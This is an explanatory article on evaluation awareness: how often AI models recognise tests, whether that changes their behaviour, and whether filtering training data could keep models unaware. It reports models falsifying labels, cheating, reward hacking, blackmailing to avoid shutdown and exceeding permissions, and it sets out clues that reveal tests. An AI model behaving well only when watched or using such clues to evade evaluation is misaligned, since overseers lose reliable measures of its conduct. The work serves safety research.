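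OpenAI measured how often GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test, using 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to AI agents. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had Astra write a new last turn, while another model simulated the tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases. The rate was 0.76% in the original, real conversations, but those came from several different models, so the gap does not show exactly how well Astra tells real conversations from simulated ones. OpenAI puts more weight on another check, in which a model saw the real and simulated versions side by side and mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

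The rates were much higher when Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra for deception and sabotage in six invented settings. They also rose when Astra reasoned longer, though longer reasoning gives a model more chances to mention a test.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that spoken awareness is only a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test and not mention it. A drop in spoken awareness therefore may not mean that a model recognises fewer tests. Anthropic found less of it in Claude Opus 4.6 than in Opus 4.5, but further analysis suggested that the newer model could often tell tests from real use without commenting on it, according to a system card passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card appeared in April 2026, made about 30% more such comments than Opus 4.6. The web page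 *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Anthropic attributed this increase mostly to more frequent refusals and a new way of phrasing them.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that asking a model afterwards whether it was being tested does not reveal whether it recognised the test during the task. The question itself may have given the model the idea.

Anthropic therefore also examines the model's internal state, using a natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes that state in ordinary words at one point in a text. A second AI system compares these descriptions with what the model wrote. In transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of Mythos 5.1, the system found cases where the descriptions referred to a test, but the model never mentioned one and behaved well. In other cases, the descriptions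 presented the setting as fake and the test as an opening for an unauthorised action, and the model took the action anyway.

In its behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had a judge model score each transcript from 1 to 10. cheema explains that a score of 6 or more means Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. The table compares these figures with the spoken ones.

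| Model | Setting | What counted | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding tasks | Spoken awareness | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding tasks | Spoken awareness | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5, very high effort | Apollo's six settings | Spoken awareness | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, very high effort | Apollo's six settings | Spoken awareness | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Apollo's six settings | Spoken awareness | 50.6% |
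| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's audit | Internal signs of a possible test | About 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's audit | Internal signs that affected a choice | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's audit | Internal signs that affected a choice | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's audit | Internal signs that affected a choice | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's audit | Internal signs that affected a choice | 43% |

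The OpenAI and Anthropic figures measure different things, so they do not show which company's models are better at recognising tests. The 43% may also understate recognition, because a transcript scores between 2 and 5 if the signs of it are weak, but also if they are clear and do not affect what the model does. However, the model that describes the internal states can be wrong, and the judge can be wrong about what influenced a choice.

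### When recognition changes the result

Developers test a model to predict how it will behave in use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will be too favourable. When a model reasons during a test about how it will be graded or monitored, OpenAI suggests treating that test much like one whose questions leaked into the training data.

In one of Apollo's settings, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because it had only three days for its tests and Astra often voiced awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions another case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model for the same reason.

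Experiments have found effects of different sizes. Researchers can steer a model by altering its internal states while it works. When Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from voicing awareness that it was being tested, the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios that offered it a tempting opportunity. Researchers can also add or delete sentences about being tested in a model's reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues in which this changed how often models acted covertly, and a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which it had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models, but that the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

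OpenAI checked whether awareness of being tested could explain why Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the simulated coding tasks. Astra took 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions overall, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test. Awareness expressed in the reasoning therefore does not explain the improvement, although awareness that the models did not express still could.

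The clearest sign of a large effect comes from a small experiment in November 2026. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Half the time, the prompt began with an extra line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

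Fable 5.2 also cheated far less than other models across peralice's wider set of traps. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. peralice concludes that Fable 5.2 mainly got better at avoiding recognisable traps, and exploits weak scoring about as much as Claude Opus 5.5. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. If they hold up, a developer that relied on such traps would have greatly overestimated how much the new model had improved.

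Anthropic has published more than most companies about how often its models recognise tests. cheema objects that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives almost no estimate of how much, or in what direction, this changes the model's behaviour. The criticism is fair, because recognising tests is a problem for testers only if it changes how the model behaves, and a model that behaved differently in just a few important tests could mislead them badly.

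Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, since nothing in a simulation can come to real harm. In the hacking exercises, Astra often considered in its reasoning that the network might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks outside targets only when it has correctly concluded they are fake, its attacks reveal much less about what it would do on a real network. The AI Security Institute does not yet know whether Astra limits its attacks in this way. It also points to earlier security incidents in which other companies' models wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated, then went beyond what they were permitted to do.

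## Can a capable model be kept unaware of its own situation?

Models can often tell a test from real use, and *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link models' comments about being tested to inflated safety scores. In 2023 the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed withholding the knowledge that lets models recognize tests. Millidge worried that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, might behave well only while people were checking. To do this, it would need to know that it is a model in training, how training works, how tests differ from real use, what its overseers want to see, and whether they can examine its internal states. Most of this information is in documents, and developers choose which documents a model trains on.

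The simplest version of the proposal would remove LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two AI safety discussion sites, and the machine-learning papers on arXiv, where researchers post much of their new work. Millidge guessed that this would remove about 80% of the relevant text. The safety discussions are a tiny part of the trillions of training tokens, so Millidge expected a large gain in safety with almost no loss of general ability. Millidge was less sure about removing the machine-learning papers, which might help a model learn to reason.

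One reader of the essay thought dropping whole websites was too crude, and suggested having a language model find and remove only text on a few subjects, such as plans for testing AI systems for deception. Millidge also wanted a stricter category for exact test procedures, which developers would keep even from the models that help them with safety research. In 2026 O'Brien gave a newer example, an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Without filtering, future models will train on detailed accounts of the incident, and O'Brien thinks it is unclear how much these accounts would help a misaligned model.

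### Stories about misbehaving AI

Some researchers want to filter text about AI because it may teach models to misbehave, a concern unrelated to tests. If many of the AI characters in a model's training data deceive people or resist being switched off, the model may do the same when told that it is an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. In March 2025 Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, proposed both filtering out such text and "upweighting positive data", according to *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise*.

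Hu, Wright and colleagues had already found, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, that training a model on descriptions of a behaviour can make the behaviour more common. A model reward hacks when it gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The researchers trained models on invented documents that said either that Claude often reward hacks or that it never does, without giving any examples. In one of the most capable models, the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second lowered it to 3.5%.

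Realistic further training greatly weakened the effects and removed nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviours. The experiment also used about 150 million tokens of text about Claude's supposed habit, a far higher concentration than a model would get from the web.

### Changing only the text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about AI. Their baseline was the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*, with a new final phase of pretraining.

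For the filtered model, the researchers removed every document that contained any of about 220 terms, such as "Skynet", "Anthropic" or "RLHF", a common training method. They also removed documents that combined a word for an intelligent machine with a negative word, such as "robot" and "kills". The filter removed 9.3% of the main pretraining data, including many documents on science, software and military topics. The researchers preferred removing too much to missing something, and one excerpt from a removed document is mostly an advertisement for a course on professional networking. They consider the filter too crude for a commercial model.

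Two more models were trained on the unfiltered text plus invented articles, papers and stories, which made up about 1% of the total. In one model's invented documents, an AI in a high-stakes situation did something harmful, while in the other's, the AI considered the harmful action but chose a good one instead.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a good action and a bad one that would help an AI gain power or avoid being shut down. In one question, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make it follow the developers' goals or secretly follow the AI's own. Articles and podcasts were the source of 2,671 questions, and the invented documents covered the same situations as these. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and no invented documents matched them. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

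| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Unfiltered, plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Filtered, plus well-behaved AIs | 4% | 4% | 16% |

Adding good examples reduced bad choices much more than filtering did. After all the models were fine-tuned as assistants in the same way, the filtered model's advantage over the unfiltered one on the article questions shrank from 14 percentage points to 4. The model trained on extra text about badly behaved AIs even did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. When they added the same kind of text only near the end of pretraining, the model was still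 worse than the unfiltered one after fine-tuning.

The 14-point gap is also weaker evidence than it looks. The unfiltered model chose the bad action 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected from a model with no preference. It was also the model most inclined to choose an answer because of its position in the list. The researchers asked every question with the answers in both orders, so this tendency would pull its score towards 50%. Repeating the training runs to see how much the results vary by chance was too expensive.

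An early draft also reported that filtered models kept their good behaviour through further training on harmless tasks, while unfiltered models regressed. The team withdrew this claim after repeating the experiment with far more data and finding that the difference disappeared.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the invented documents on a more capable model, similar in size to its o4-mini. It trained one copy on documents about well-behaved AIs and another on documents about badly behaved ones, then trained both to reason through mathematics and programming problems. The copies still differed in the expected direction on Tice and colleagues' questions, though by less. They did not differ consistently on more realistic tests, in which they chatted with users or worked as agents.

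Anthropic had better results with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude models had blackmailed engineers in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. They think Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on expectations it had most likely learned from science fiction. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, without removing any science fiction from the original data. Blackmail was also one of the few tests on which OpenAI's copy with the good examples did better than the one with the bad examples. The documents may therefore help most in situations that resemble a story.

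These experiments somewhat support the idea of self-fulfilling misalignment, but they give little reason to filter training data because of it. Turner has called the idea "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios about advanced AI, argues that thousands of stories about good and bad AIs already exist, so one more makes almost no difference. If later experiments show a serious problem, the group would want AI companies to clean their training data, not writers to stop discussing the risks. O'Brien, who worked on the alignment pretraining study, thinks the effect is real but is unsure whether it is among the most important risks.

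One of the study's authors wrote in an online discussion that the team did not expect to recommend filtering out text about AI. The team prefers training models on good examples, which is nearly the opposite of what Millidge proposed. These examples describe AIs that notice a chance to misbehave and decline it. In one that OpenAI reprints, an AI checks another AI's code in a secure data centre. A model trained on millions of such documents will probably know more about oversight. OpenAI warns that this training might reduce misbehaviour in tests by making models better at recognising tests, without making them behave better in real use.

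### Which facts can developers withhold?

Tice and colleagues measured how their models behaved, not what the models knew about themselves. Their questions to the newly pretrained models began by telling each model that it was an AI. The study therefore doesn't show whether filtering can keep a model unaware of its situation. The answer probably differs for each part of that awareness.

The hardest fact to withhold from a model is that it is an AI. A developer would have to remove news, novels, product manuals and software documentation as well as research papers. Even Tice and colleagues' broad filter left some basic knowledge of AI in place. Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, shows how far a developer might have to go. It must have learned almost nothing about language models in pretraining, but it also missed nearly a century of science. Removing so much text would serve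 little purpose, because developers deliberately teach assistants that they are AI.

Hiding the fact that people test AI models is nearly as hard. A model that knows how companies test cars and medicines can guess that they also test AI, and the scored tasks in its reinforcement learning give it more evidence. This fact is derivable, rather than hinted or arbitrary, under the classification given earlier, and a more capable model will derive it more easily.

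A model has to infer from hints whether its current task is a test, and most of those hints are in the task itself. Filtering the training data can still make them less useful. Suppose 1 in 100 of a model's tasks is a test, and a certain kind of scenario is 100 times more likely in a test than in real use. A model that has read about such tests can recognize how strong this clue is and raise its estimate of the probability of a test from 1% to about 50%. A model that has not read about them might only find the scenario odd and treat it as 5 times more likely in a test, which gives about 5%. But three independent clues of that strength would raise the probability to about 56%, so filtering out published tests would help most with short tasks that contain few clues.

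A developer can, however, make the content and date of a particular test arbitrary. If it writes new scenarios for each model, keeps them off the web and picks the date at random, the model cannot work out these details in advance. Kutasov and colleagues had this advantage by accident, because they worked mostly with models that Anthropic had pretrained before it published the blackmail scenario. Those models could not have learned about the scenario in pretraining, but later models can, unless their developers filter it out.

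Details of tests can also reach a model through fine-tuning. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on invented scenarios similar to the blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but it still misbehaved in less similar situations far more often than later models did. Testers also saw both models comment on being tested. Practice on test-like scenarios may have taught the models to recognise such scenarios, though Kutasov and colleagues do not make this connection. A developer that wants to keep a test secret therefore has to restrict its own fine-tuning data as well as the text it takes from the web.

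If a company never publishes its test scenarios, outside researchers cannot repeat the test or judge whether it measured what the company says it did. A company could let an outside evaluator write the scenarios and publish them after the model's release, but it would then need new ones for the next model. The new scenarios may share a recognisable style with the old ones if the same people or the same AI system wrote both.

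### Search, memory and long tasks

As with biology, web search can restore most of the general knowledge that a filter removes. The developer could block certain websites, but people copy and discuss the same material elsewhere. Unpublished test details are safer because a search can't find them.

Search also affects whether a model can tell that it is being tested. In real use, an agent can compare what its user tells it with the rest of the web. Testers cannot simply connect the model to the real web if the test involves dangerous actions. They can imitate the web, which is difficult to do well, or turn search off, which makes the test less like real use.

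Stored memory is a particular problem for secret tests. An assistant that keeps notes between sessions may carry the contents of a test into later sessions. Developers can prevent this by deleting the notes or testing a separate copy. But an assistant that normally has months of notes about its user would then start the test with none, so the testers would have to invent a convincing history.

Long tasks give a model more chances to work out whether it is being tested. A simulated office must stay consistent through days of emails, files and software errors, and every mistake is a clue that the office is simulated. A long task can also convince a model that it is not in a test, because a tester would rarely set up months of detailed work that is useful to a real client. This is also a problem, because a test predicts behaviour only if the model cannot recognise real use either. A misaligned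 model that could not tell whether short tasks were real might behave well in all of them and misbehave only in long tasks that it was confident were real.

### What ignorance costs

Many plans for making AI safe rely on models to do part of the research, and a model that has read nothing about the field would be a poor assistant. Millidge proposes training a model without material about the field, checking that it is safe, and only then fine-tuning it on safety research under close supervision. But the checks would cover only the model as it was before fine-tuning. The developer would have to check it again afterward, when it would already know what Millidge wanted to hide.

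Filtering would also make models less useful to people with questions about AI. The author who did not expect to recommend filtering thought it would make models dramatically worse at reasoning about AI, including when they advise policymakers and the public about its risks. Ordinary benchmarks would probably not show this. Tice and colleagues' filtered model averaged 48% on seven tests of general ability, compared with 49% for the unfiltered one, but none of those tests focuses on AI. They hardly measure the knowledge a model needs to help a nurse decide whether to trust an AI diagnosis, or to explain to a legislator how companies test their models.

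Filtering could even make a model behave worse. A filter would remove much of the writing on why an AI should not cheat on a task or interfere with its own monitoring. One critic of filtering argued that a model with no knowledge of reward hacking might try it less often in training. But if the model did stumble on a trick and got rewarded for it, it would understand less about why the trick was wrong, and might learn a broader bad lesson.

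Tice and colleagues found a possible sign of such a problem. Before fine-tuning, their filtered model gave more manipulative, narcissistic and callous answers on a personality test than the unfiltered one. They think the filtered model had learned little about how an AI system should respond, so its answers were closer to random. Fine-tuning removed most of the differences between the models.

Withholding information differs from lying. A developer that leaves a paper out of the training data has not told the model anything false. But training the model to believe that nobody tests AI systems, or telling it that a simulated emergency is real, does deceive it. Millidge suggested that if removing research damaged a model's abilities too much, developers might replace the research with plausible but subtly wrong text, partly to mislead a misaligned model. An assistant trained on this text would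 repeat the errors to its users. There is also little evidence that this would work, since O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach models false biology and saw no convincing benefit.

A developer also needs its models to believe what it says. Clearer instructions about the internet nearly eliminated GPT-6 Astra's malicious actions in the AI Security Institute's exercises. If a developer often lies to its models about their circumstances, a capable model may learn to doubt true statements too, including a warning that a computer system is real. That would be dangerous, because models have already exceeded their permissions after wrongly deciding that a real system was simulated. Whether the deception also wrongs the model depends on whether models have interests, which philosophers dispute.

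Some deception is hard to avoid, because if a model is told that a task is a test, the result shows only how it behaves when it knows it is being tested. A developer could reduce the problem by telling its models that some tasks are tests and that it will not always identify them, much as companies warn staff that they will send fake phishing emails. The developer would then hide only which tasks are tests, since a capable model would work out anyway that tests exist.

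### Making tests more like real use

Developers can instead remove clues from the tests and leave the model's general knowledge alone. In one deception test, OpenAI used real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. It selected conversations in which models often gave deceptive answers, then had the tested model write the next reply. Real users wrote their side, so the text contains few of the oddities of an invented scenario.

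Building tests from real conversations addresses the hardest part of the problem, because most clues that a task is a test are in the task itself. It also doesn't make the model less useful. But users' conversations may still reveal who wrote them after the names are removed, as the experiments with hospital notes showed. The method also works best for testing ordinary behaviour. A developer that wants to know what a model would do with a chance to copy itself or disable its monitoring will find few real conversations to start from, and will have to invent the rest.

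For such rare situations, the developer needs scenarios that are realistic and whose details stay secret. It can use real files and software where this is safe, and keep the scenarios out of every later training set. Neither measure requires the model to be ignorant of AI. The developer would need to renew both regularly, because a more capable model can notice smaller flaws in a simulation, and a scenario is no longer secret once somebody publishes it or trains on it.

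A developer could find out whether withholding adds anything by training two otherwise identical models, one with text about AI testing and one without, and giving both the same realistic tests. It would have to measure how often each model recognises a test as well as how it behaves, since less misbehaviour could mean either better conduct or better recognition of tests. Other researchers could begin with the models and filtered data that Tice and colleagues have released. But those models are too small to carry out the long tasks in which recognition matters most, so the experiment would eventually need a much larger pair.
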